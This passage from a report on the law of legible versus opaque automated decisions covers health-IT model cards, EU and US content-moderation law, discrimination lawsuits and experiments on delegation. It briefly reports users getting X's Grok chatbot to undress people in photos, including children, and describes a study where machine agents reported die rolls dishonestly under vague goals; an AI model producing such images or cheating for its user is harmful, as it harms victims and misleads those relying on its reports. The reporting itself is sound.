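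Like New York City's hiring law, this put the heavier duty on learned systems. A record vendor had less to disclose for a guideline-based reminder than for a fitted risk score, even if the score had only five lines. But the label had to give facts about development and performance, and no one had to be able to trace a result. Vendors had to fill in the same items for a short learned scorecard as for a set of boosted trees.

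ONC has now repealed these requirements. It published the final version of HTI-5, a deregulatory rule, on 28 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the model cards (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule drops only 14 criteria but still removes the model cards. It also removes the duties to manage risks and to keep the information up to date, according to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

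*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives the office's reasons. ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Most public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety, and how often clinicians opened the cards is weak evidence about whether those staff used them.

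Leaving safety to the FDA also leaves a gap, since many of these tools avoid device regulation, but the gap is limited. A vendor that relies on the fourth criterion still needs to tell doctors about its inputs, data and validation, which covers much of what was on the card. A sepsis alarm, one of the best-known predictive tools in hospitals, is a device under the FDA's guidance. But no certifier will check the exempt vendor's documentation, and a score that a hospital uses only to plan staffing may have no medical purpose for the FDA to regulate.

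Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to record how often staff overrule a tool. Such records can reveal frequent disagreement. In Medicare's trial of AI-assisted treatment approval, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. The reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the cases that the software had not approved.

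## Content moderation rules compared: written policies, learned classifiers and legal protection

An online marketplace bans the sale of weapons. A woman posts "Chef's knife for sale, €40", and the platform's software removes the post. The software could be a keyword filter, which removes any post that contains both a price and a word from a list of 200 weapons. It could also be a learned classifier, trained on posts that moderators had removed, which scored this post as 93% likely to be a weapons advert, above its 90% threshold for removal.

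The platform also has to decide how to order the remaining posts. It could show the newest first, or use a learned recommender that predicts which posts each user will click on.

The platform has a written policy against weapons whichever software it uses, but that policy alone doesn't make its moderation legible. Nobody can trace how a post leads to a removal from the words "no weapons" or "no hateful content", because someone or something still has to decide what counts. The keyword list and the newest-first feed are legible, unlike the classifier and the recommender.

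### Four duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to others since February 2024. Its duties cover "automated means" and "recommender systems", according to the final text from the Council of the European Union, and both terms include software with hand-written rules. A platform that writes its own keyword list therefore still has these duties, whereas an employer can avoid New York City's audit by writing its own checklist.

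The first duty is to publish moderation terms that describe the platform's policies and tools in plain language, including any algorithmic decision-making. "We use automated tools to find weapons adverts" describes the keyword filter and the classifier equally well. The Act doesn't expressly require the platform to publish the keyword list, and if the platform did, sellers would start writing "kn1fe" to evade the filter. The filter, though more legible, would be easier to check only if the platform published more than this general description.

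When the platform removes or demotes a post, it must also send the user a statement of reasons. In the statement, the platform must give the facts it relied on, say whether software was involved, name the term the post broke and explain why. With the filter, the platform can write that the post contained the word "knife" and a price. The seller can see the mistake immediately and reply that a chef's knife is a kitchen tool. With the classifier, the platform might write only that an automated system found a breach of the weapons policy.

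The second answer is harder to dispute, but it may be lawful. The Act requires a platform to explain why the post conflicts with the policy, which the platform can do without knowing how its model works. An American lender, by contrast, has to name the factors it actually considered. The European statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) finds no benchmark or interpretive guidance for that standard.

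The right to complain makes up for some of this. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't leave them to software alone. A person who compares the seller's post with the weapons policy should notice the mistake whichever system made it. If the complaint fails, the seller can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision isn't binding. If the body sides with her, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. Precise reasons help users with good cases win, which costs the platform money, but they may also discourage hopeless complaints.

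Platforms must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools every year, apart from most small firms. Here the learned system may have the advantage. Suppose each system removes 10,000 of the 5 million posts on the marketplace, and reviewers then estimate how many removals were wrong. These figures are invented:

| System | Wrong removals | Share of removals | Share of all posts |
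|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 3,000 | 30% | 0.06% |
| Learned classifier | 1,000 | 10% | 0.02% |

A keyword filter that can't tell a chef's knife from a combat knife will make many mistakes, so an honest report of error rates would make the classifier look better. But the Act doesn't specify which error rate to report, so a platform using the filter could report 0.06% and look better than a competitor that reports 10%. An outsider with the keyword list could at least test the filter on sample posts, while checking the classifier's figure requires access to the model or to a sample of its removals.

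The last of the four duties, on ranking, requires a platform to state the main parameters of its recommender, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. "Newest first" is a complete answer, and users can check it against the times on the posts. A platform with a learned recommender might list past clicks, location and the popularity of a post. That list could be accurate, yet users would learn very little from it about why they see a particular advert. It would also remain accurate after engineers retrained the model and changed the feed completely.

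Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A newest-first feed is the obvious way to comply, although a learned model that showed everyone the same popular posts would also qualify. These platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms if the European Commission or the national regulator asks. A platform with a keyword list can hand over the list, while one with a classifier can hand over test results and a description of the training but may be unable to explain why a chef's knife scored 93%.

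### What the statements of reasons contain

Platforms send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements submitted over ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited a breach of their own terms in 99.8% of them and illegal content in 0.2%.

Most of the explanations were templates. The field for the facts behind a decision is mandatory and allows up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping entered the same text in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok wrote in 98.5% of its statements that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook's entries averaged 55 characters, and it gave the same ground for every breach of its terms, a violation of "sections 3.2". The optional field for a link to the relevant rule was empty 99.9% of the time.

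The most automated platforms weren't the vaguest, which is evidence that learned systems didn't cause this vagueness. AliExpress decided most cases automatically and gave the most specific explanations, such as telling a seller that a product had the wrong brand name. Google Shopping was also highly automated, and although its facts were boilerplate, it often named a precise ground, such as a promotional overlay on an image. X reported no automation, and its facts averaged 59 characters. How specific a platform's reasons are seems to depend more on what it chooses to write than on automation, and perhaps also on what it moderates, since a wrong brand name is easier to describe than harassment.

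This is weak evidence about legibility. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that every published statement includes whether the decision was automated, but platforms don't have to disclose whether the software was a keyword list or a neural network. Users may also receive more detail than the database contains.

The database's design encourages vague answers too. Ranucci and colleagues point out that a platform must choose one of 17 categories, including "other violation" of its terms, which describes any breach of them. The subcategories of "other violation" include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. The researchers also used a language model to sort the written terms of 31 services into the categories, and 21.4% of its assignments went to "other violation". That figure is unreliable, because a human reader agreed with only 12% of the sampled assignments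 to this category.

The written rules are often no clearer than the reasons platforms give. Ranucci and colleagues cite a study of 100 TikTok statements, which found that both the statements and the clauses they cited were frequently broad. A link to a broad clause gives a user little more to argue with than a template does.

### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *X's €120 million fine a first under DSA* (2025), the breaches were a deceptive blue checkmark, an inadequate advertising archive and a failure to give researchers public data. X had to propose a remedy for the checkmark within 60 working days and fix the other two problems within 90, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services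 Act*. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's corrective measures in July 2026.

The checkmark rule was very legible, since anyone who paid could get a "verified" badge, and that probably made the breach easier to prove. The same decision also punished secrecy, because the other two breaches were about withholding information.

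EU regulators have since targeted learned recommenders. In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design, including its infinite scroll. TikTok called the finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker (2026), *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission objected to similar features of Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). On 6 November it made a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed itself. The more a user interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Officials described the finding as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin (2026), *EU accuses TikTok of trapping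 users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that the EU's case against TikTok rests on the largest platforms' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Because of these duties, an opaque design gives a platform less legal protection. Anyone with test accounts can observe a feed narrowing towards sad videos without inspecting the model, and the platform must then show that it studied the problem and took reasonable measures.

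The risk reports can become evidence. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own assessments, but that investigators found it hadn't analysed them properly. On 3 December the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam adverts, saying that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). A cautious lawyer might want to put less in such reports, but an inadequate assessment is also a breach, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

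The second case against X will test what happens when a platform leaves a system out of its risk reports. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got X's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three risk reports had mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission is still investigating. If it lets X choose which systems its reports cover, platforms will have a reason to leave out their least predictable ones.

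None of these cases depends on a vague statement of reasons or a misleading error rate, so platforms have so far faced little legal risk from giving template answers on either subject.

### American law: when neutral means passive

US federal law imposes no comparable duties, so the main question there is when a platform is liable for what users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a platform from being treated as the publisher or speaker of other people's content. The protection does not apply when the platform helps develop the unlawful content.

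In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect a website for making people choose their sex, sexual orientation and family status from menus and using the answers to filter listings. Section 230 did protect the website's open text box, even though some users wrote discriminatory preferences there, because the court considered the box a neutral tool. (The website eventually won on other grounds.) The menus resemble the explicit line in a lender's points table. A recommender that learned from clicks which users prefer to live with women could produce many of the same matches without the website asking users about sex.

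Later courts extended the idea to recommendations. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying drugs from someone he met on a social network. The network had recommended groups to its users, but it used the same tools whatever the subject, and the court held it immune. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the court reached a similar result for an algorithm that allegedly spread Hamas content, partly because the algorithm used the same factors to match posts to users regardless of topic.

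In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court applied a different law, on aiding terrorism, and didn't interpret Section 230. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, whose recommenders had shown the group's content to users. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation. The algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", and the companies had at most failed to stop the group from using a general system they had built.

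These cases make it risky for a designer to write down a preference for particular content. An instruction to promote videos about fighting to angry young men would look like active help, while a model that learned the same pattern from clicks would look neutral. But a newest-first feed is also neutral, and anyone can understand its ranking rule. The doctrine therefore rewards opacity only if the platform wants the benefits of favouring certain content and would rather have a model learn the preference than write it down.

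### When the platform is the speaker

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives platforms the opposite incentive. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and orders posts by its own content standards, and that the First Amendment protects those choices much as it protects a newspaper editor's.

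The majority did not address feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Barrett, in a concurring opinion, imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights had then made the choice. Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, raised a similar doubt about models whose decisions even their creators can't explain. Neither opinion is binding, but if courts adopted Alito's reasoning, a model's legibility would be relevant to constitutional protection.

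The marketplace's keyword list clearly reflects a human choice. A classifier trained on moderators' decisions under a written policy probably does too, since it applies their standard, if imperfectly. It is less clear whether a language model with a one-word instruction does. A platform that wants to be sure of protection should write detailed, readable standards, test the model against them and keep the results. This doesn't necessarily require a readable model.

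Being treated as a speaker can also expose a platform to liability. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. A federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech, so it didn't block the claim. The court noted that the feed used factors such as the girl's age as well as her activity on the app, and that the result might have been different if she had searched for the video. On this reasoning, a platform can lower its risk by relying on search, or perhaps on a newest-first feed, but not by making its recommender harder to read.

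Other courts have been reluctant to follow. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook from a claim that its algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court considered arranging other people's posts a normal part of publishing. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a case about a mass shooting in Buffalo, a New York appeals court ruled three to two for the platforms. The majority added that if recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead.

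That alternative protection isn't certain. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court largely refused to block California's law on addictive feeds for children. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how the particular algorithm works. The table summarises how the two lines of authority treat each design. The entries for newest-first feeds and instructed AI tools are inferences, since none of these decisions involved either.

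| Design | Section 230, most courts | Section 230 under *Anderson* | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-first feed | Protected | Probably protected | Weak claim, no content standard |
| Feed ranked by written content standards | Protected, unless the standards help make content unlawful | Probably unprotected as the platform's own speech | Strong claim |
| Learned feed, user behaviour only | Protected as neutral | Unsettled | Left open in *Moody* |
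| Learned feed, behaviour and other factors | Usually protected | Unprotected | Depends on the facts |
| AI tool told to remove "hateful" posts | Usually protected | Unsettled | Barrett's open question |

A platform also has some freedom to describe a learned feed differently in different cases, calling it neutral when a victim sues and editorial when a state tries to regulate it. A published ranking rule makes this much harder because both courts can read it. But judges can order evidence about how a learned feed works, and they have more reason to do so after *Bonta*.

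### When a written rule costs more

A platform can be sued for not following its own written rules. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), an anonymous messaging app had promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others, and allegedly never did. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't block misrepresentation claims against the app. The app could have avoided those claims by promising less, whatever software it used. Written standards can also leak, as Meta's internal rules for its chatbots did in 2025.

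For ordinary removals, however, a written rule seems to place little extra burden on a platform. In Europe, it makes removals easier to explain and audit, though its errors are easier to dispute and a crude keyword list may produce more of them. In the United States, Section 230 usually protects a removal whether or not it follows a written rule, and clear standards strengthen the platform's First Amendment claim.

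In ranking, a written rule can carry more legal risk than a learned model if it openly favours content that later harms someone. Outside the courts that follow *Anderson*, an American platform is probably safer with a learned model that reaches the same result from clicks. In Europe that advantage is shrinking, because the Commission can object to a feed's effects on its users. However, its findings against TikTok's recommender are still preliminary, whereas it has already fined X for a checkmark that was easy to understand.

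## Which systems have been caught: lawsuits, settlements and investigations

If readable rules like the one behind X's checkmark are generally easier to punish, lawsuits and settlements over automated decisions should often involve written criteria and rarely involve learned models. Some cases fit that pattern, but in others, organisations got into trouble because nobody could check their systems.

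### Two settlements over written rules

In 2020 iTutorGroup was recruiting tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that the company had programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to HR Dive, one applicant gave her real date of birth and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

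The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants (Insurance Journal, 2023), or at most about $1,800 each. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) describes the case as the agency's first over AI discrimination in hiring, although the alleged rule consisted of only two age limits.

The applicant never read that rule, but she tested its outcomes with two applications. The result was clear because a single input decided the outcome. A ranking model that inferred age from her graduation year and the length of her career might have rejected both applications, and she would have learned nothing from the test. The age limits would also have made intent easy to prove, since somebody had to choose 55 and 60.

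The student lender Earnest settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million on 10 July 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. One variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the state alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A separate "knockout rule" rejected anyone without at least a green card before Earnest considered whether they could repay. Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed to stop using both criteria, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

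The state found these criteria by investigating Earnest's lending practices. Because each was a separate, named item, investigators could determine exactly when Earnest had used it. Earnest stopped using the default-rate variable in September 2017 but still had to answer for it almost eight years later. It would have been much harder to show that a retired boosted-tree model had relied on the same information.

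But much of the case concerned decisions nobody could trace. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could overrule the model without any policy on when to do so, and they did not routinely record why. Staff chose reasons for refusals from a drop-down menu that left out some of the real ones. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons, and when it failed, an employee had to work out why the model had refused someone without any insight into how the model worked. The state treated all this as unlawful too, along with Earnest's failure to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest could have reduced its legal exposure by deleting two criteria, whereas replacing the whole scorecard with an opaque model would have made its refusal letters even harder to get right.

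### One university, two admissions systems

Neither settlement shows what would have happened to a less legible system with the same fault. The closest comparison comes from the University of Michigan, where people rather than software made the decisions.

Michigan's undergraduate college scored applicants on a 150-point scale, and 100 points guaranteed admission. Members of underrepresented minorities automatically got 20 points. A perfect SAT score was worth 12, and extraordinary artistic talent at most 5. The law school also considered race, but its staff read each file as a whole and assigned no fixed points. White applicants sued both schools. On 23 June 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the points table in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, by six votes to three, and upheld the law school's holistic review in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, by five to four.

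Justice Souter, dissenting in *Gratz*, argued that any system that counts race in an applicant's favour gives it some value, and that the college was using numbers to do what the law school did without them. Plans that guarantee university places to the top pupils of every high school can raise minority enrolment without mentioning race, but Souter considered them just as race-conscious as the points table. He objected to a doctrine in which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball", and would rather have given Michigan credit for its frankness.

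Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, treated the difference as substantive. The automatic 20 points decided the outcome for almost every minimally qualified minority applicant, but the Constitution required the college to consider each person individually. He held that the number of applications did not excuse the college from doing so. Justice Ginsburg had predicted that universities would get similar results through "winks, nods, and disguises" if they could not use such points. Rehnquist replied that the remedy for such violations was to make universities obey the Constitution, not to change it to fit their conduct.

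The two systems probably differed, but nobody could measure by how much because the law school had no weights to compare with the 20 points. Rehnquist tried an outcome audit in his *Grutter* dissent. Black applicants made up 9.7% of the law school's applicants and 9.4% of those it admitted in 1995, and 7.5% and 7.3% in 2000. He concluded that the school was aiming for proportional admissions, but five justices were not persuaded.

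In 2023, the Supreme Court removed the legal distinction between point systems and holistic review. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, although both used holistic review. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but they can't give weight to race itself, whether or not they use points.

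It is still much easier to prove that a university considered race if it used a points table than if it used holistic reading. The case against Harvard took more than eight years and needed rival economists to model thousands of past decisions. The Court cited a finding from that kind of analysis that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. The plaintiffs in the Michigan case could simply cite the 20 points in its table. A university that wanted to evade the 2023 ruling would therefore be safer with holistic reading than with a table.

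### Secret scores in government

Government agencies have had more trouble defending systems that nobody can check. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly on a score calculated by SAS, a private software company. The score compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

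SAS treated its methods as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could see how it calculated the scores, according to Education Week (2017). The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that the district did not verify the scores, and that the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. The court added that the district did not promptly correct mistakes, because correcting one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's.

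The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. The controllers won because they could not test the evidence themselves, and he held that the same principle protected the teachers. He let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go ahead but rejected the rest, including the claim that the scores were irrational. In his view, governments may use imprecise tools if people can check the results.

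In the judge's view, the proper remedy was to stop the district from using secret scores for such decisions, not to make SAS reveal its code. Houston settled in October 2017, and the American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in effect ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. SAS kept its code secret but lost a use for its product, which gives vendors a good reason to sell public employers systems they can check. Someone rejected by a private employer's ranking model could not rely on the same constitutional rule, however, because it binds only government bodies. They would also lack the protected interest in the job that the teachers had under their contracts.

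Arkansas lost on narrower grounds after it replaced nurses' assessments with an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. People who sued alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against its use. By 2018 the algorithm was setting hours in a programme that served about 8,800 people, according to Arkansas Online's *Judge* (2018).

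A judge then barred the method because the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. The ban was to last only until the state adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, so the state could return to the same algorithm by announcing it correctly. The state later paid $460,000 to settle a separate lawsuit over cuts in the same programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

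The Arkansas algorithm was a set of written rules, and its faults were easy to understand once lawyers could question the people responsible. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly reduced people's hours. Idaho at first called its formula for disability budgets a trade secret. After a court made the state disclose it, the plaintiffs' experts found serious faults in the data behind it, and a federal judge ruled against the state in 2016. Secrecy delayed both cases, but after disclosure, experts could read the rules, which helped the plaintiffs.

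### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American case against learned hiring software is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and says he got none. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint, partly because his own experience wasn't enough to show a broad disparity, according to Proskauer.

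His second complaint did better, although he still had not seen the model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) accepted that the rejections made disparate impact plausible, because they came from many employers in different industries that had Workday's software in common. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor. The judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about the disparity would not show that Workday intended it.

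The court also explained when a software company shares an employer's liability. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday could be liable because its customers had allegedly handed part of that choice to its software. A vendor is therefore safer from liability if its software only applies an employer's written criteria than if it judges applicants, but the employer's own liability does not shrink in the same way.

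In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday. She reasoned in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the applicants could all use the same evidence about how the system worked and whom it affected. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, and a claim that the software used employment gaps as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its software considers only qualifications.

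More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people. Customers decide which features to switch on, and applicants usually can't tell which ones an employer used. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison could matter a great deal if the two groups of employers had similar rejection rates, but the plaintiffs' accounts can't establish those rates. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

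Opacity has not stopped the Workday case from getting this far, and it may have increased the potential liability. iTutorGroup's rule affected a few hundred people at one company. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and Workday says the proposed classes could include millions of applicants. The vendor of a widely sold model may be less likely to lose in court but face a far larger loss if it does.

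### Proving intent and causation

Mobley's failed intent claims illustrate a problem that Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, considers general. Courts usually infer intent from what people said, wrote and knew. A black-box model doesn't reveal why it produced a result, and its owner may not have been able to predict that result, so a court can infer little from it about what the owner intended.

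Bathaee divides legal tests of intent into three groups. Some concern whether a person wanted a particular effect, as in market manipulation. Others concern the reasons for a decision. The third group limits which claims can succeed, and includes the test for discriminatory intent under the Constitution. Opaque models make all three kinds hard to satisfy. They also make causation hard to prove, because it often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable.

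He proposes a sliding scale. The usual tests would still apply where a person decides with some help from AI. Where the AI acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its owner set and how carefully the owner monitored it. An unsupervised opaque model would then be a legal risk in itself. He rejects strict liability, which means paying for harm regardless of fault, because owners can't take precautions against results they can't foresee. That objection is weaker when an owner has a choice of designs, since a lender that can't predict what its boosted trees will do can buy the points table instead.

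The Workday case supports him on intent more than on causation. The judge would not have inferred intent from a human manager's mere awareness of a disparity either, so a human decision-maker would have had some of the same protection. On causation, she found the pattern and timing of the rejections enough for the case to continue, though Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has since declined to give an opinion on it.

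*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, is the main reply to this kind of argument. They argue that people are opaque too, and may lie about their reasons or not know them. But an investigator can give an algorithm the same application twice with one detail changed, and repeat this for 10,000 applicants. A recruiter would get tired and start to recognise the applications. They also distinguish the program that screens applicants from the process that trained it. Even if the program is unreadable, people chose what it should predict, which inputs it could use and which past cases it learned from. Investigators can examine those choices if the firm has kept the records.

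This is a good argument for choosing an opaque model over a law school's holistic review, but a weaker one for choosing it over a points table, which an investigator can both read and rerun. The argument also assumes that outsiders can get the model and suitable data, and Mobley's lawyers have not gotten everything they wanted. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from them.

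The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports to federal agencies about its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools to hire. But according to Workday, the data they obtained does not include applicants' ages, so their expert could not analyse age. Maatman and colleagues, who are employment lawyers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged. A firm that follows this advice can rerun its model as often as it likes without showing the results to the people suing it.

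### The city that released its model

Rotterdam let outsiders run such tests. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, which helped officials decide whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the model and its code, and the city provided both. It also released the training data by accident. Other authorities in Europe refused similar requests, often arguing that disclosure would help people cheat.

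The model was made of boosted trees with 315 inputs, so nobody could have understood it just by reading it. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED changed individual characteristics and checked how the scores changed. They showed that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Some inputs were caseworkers' subjective impressions.

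The investigation supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument, since testing revealed a lot about an opaque model. It also shows a disadvantage of cooperating. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model, partly because of criticism from its own audit office, yet the model's faults received detailed international coverage. Cities that refused to disclose theirs may have had worse models, but journalists could only report the refusal. The difference in exposure in this case came from disclosure, so even a city with a simple scorecard could have avoided the same coverage by keeping the scorecard secret.

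### The violations that nobody finds

These cases can't show which design breaks the law more often, because a violation enters the record only if someone notices it and has the means to pursue it. The iTutorGroup applicant happened to apply twice, Massachusetts had investigators, and Houston's teachers had a union. According to Claims Journal, experts think there have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools partly because many applicants don't know employers use them and partly because such cases are complex.

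Suppose that equal numbers of legible and opaque systems are in use, and each kind produces 30 successful cases. These invented figures show two ways it could happen:

| Systems | Violations | Chance that someone proves each one | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 100 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Opaque, if violations are three times as common | 300 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Opaque, if violations are equally common | 100 | 0.30 | 30 |

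The second and third rows have the same number of cases, but opacity hides most violations in the second and no more than a legible design would in the third. The actual record is even harder to interpret because nobody knows how many systems of each kind are in use. Several cases also ended without a finding of fault. iTutorGroup and Earnest both denied the allegations when they settled.

Checking systems at random, whether or not anyone had complained, would give better evidence. The New York State Comptroller's review of New York City's hiring law comes closest, because it found far more problems than the city had, a rare measure of how many violations an enforcer overlooks. But the law barely covers hand-written checklists, so the review can't show whether the city would have caught more violations involving checklists.

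## Experiments on deniability and blame

Lawsuit records omit violations that nobody noticed. In laboratory experiments, however, researchers see every choice participants make, so they can test two assumptions behind the idea that people benefit from opacity. The first is that people ask for worse results when they don't have to state them explicitly, and the second is that others then blame them less.

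### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls shown on a screen. People earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers randomly assigned how each person could instruct it.

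| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Program following rules | Wrote down what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

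Writing the rules resembles writing a points table. A lender that trains boosted trees instead chooses past cases and a target to predict, which is closer to choosing examples or setting the dial. To cheat with written rules, a participant had to write a rule like "if the die shows 2, report 6". Even so, honesty with written rules was 20 percentage points lower than when people reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

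The task had no fine for a false report, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain these differences. The researchers think giving a vague instruction feels less wrong, because people can get the extra money without telling the machine to lie. If they are right, some managers would prefer to give vague instructions even if no law applied to them.

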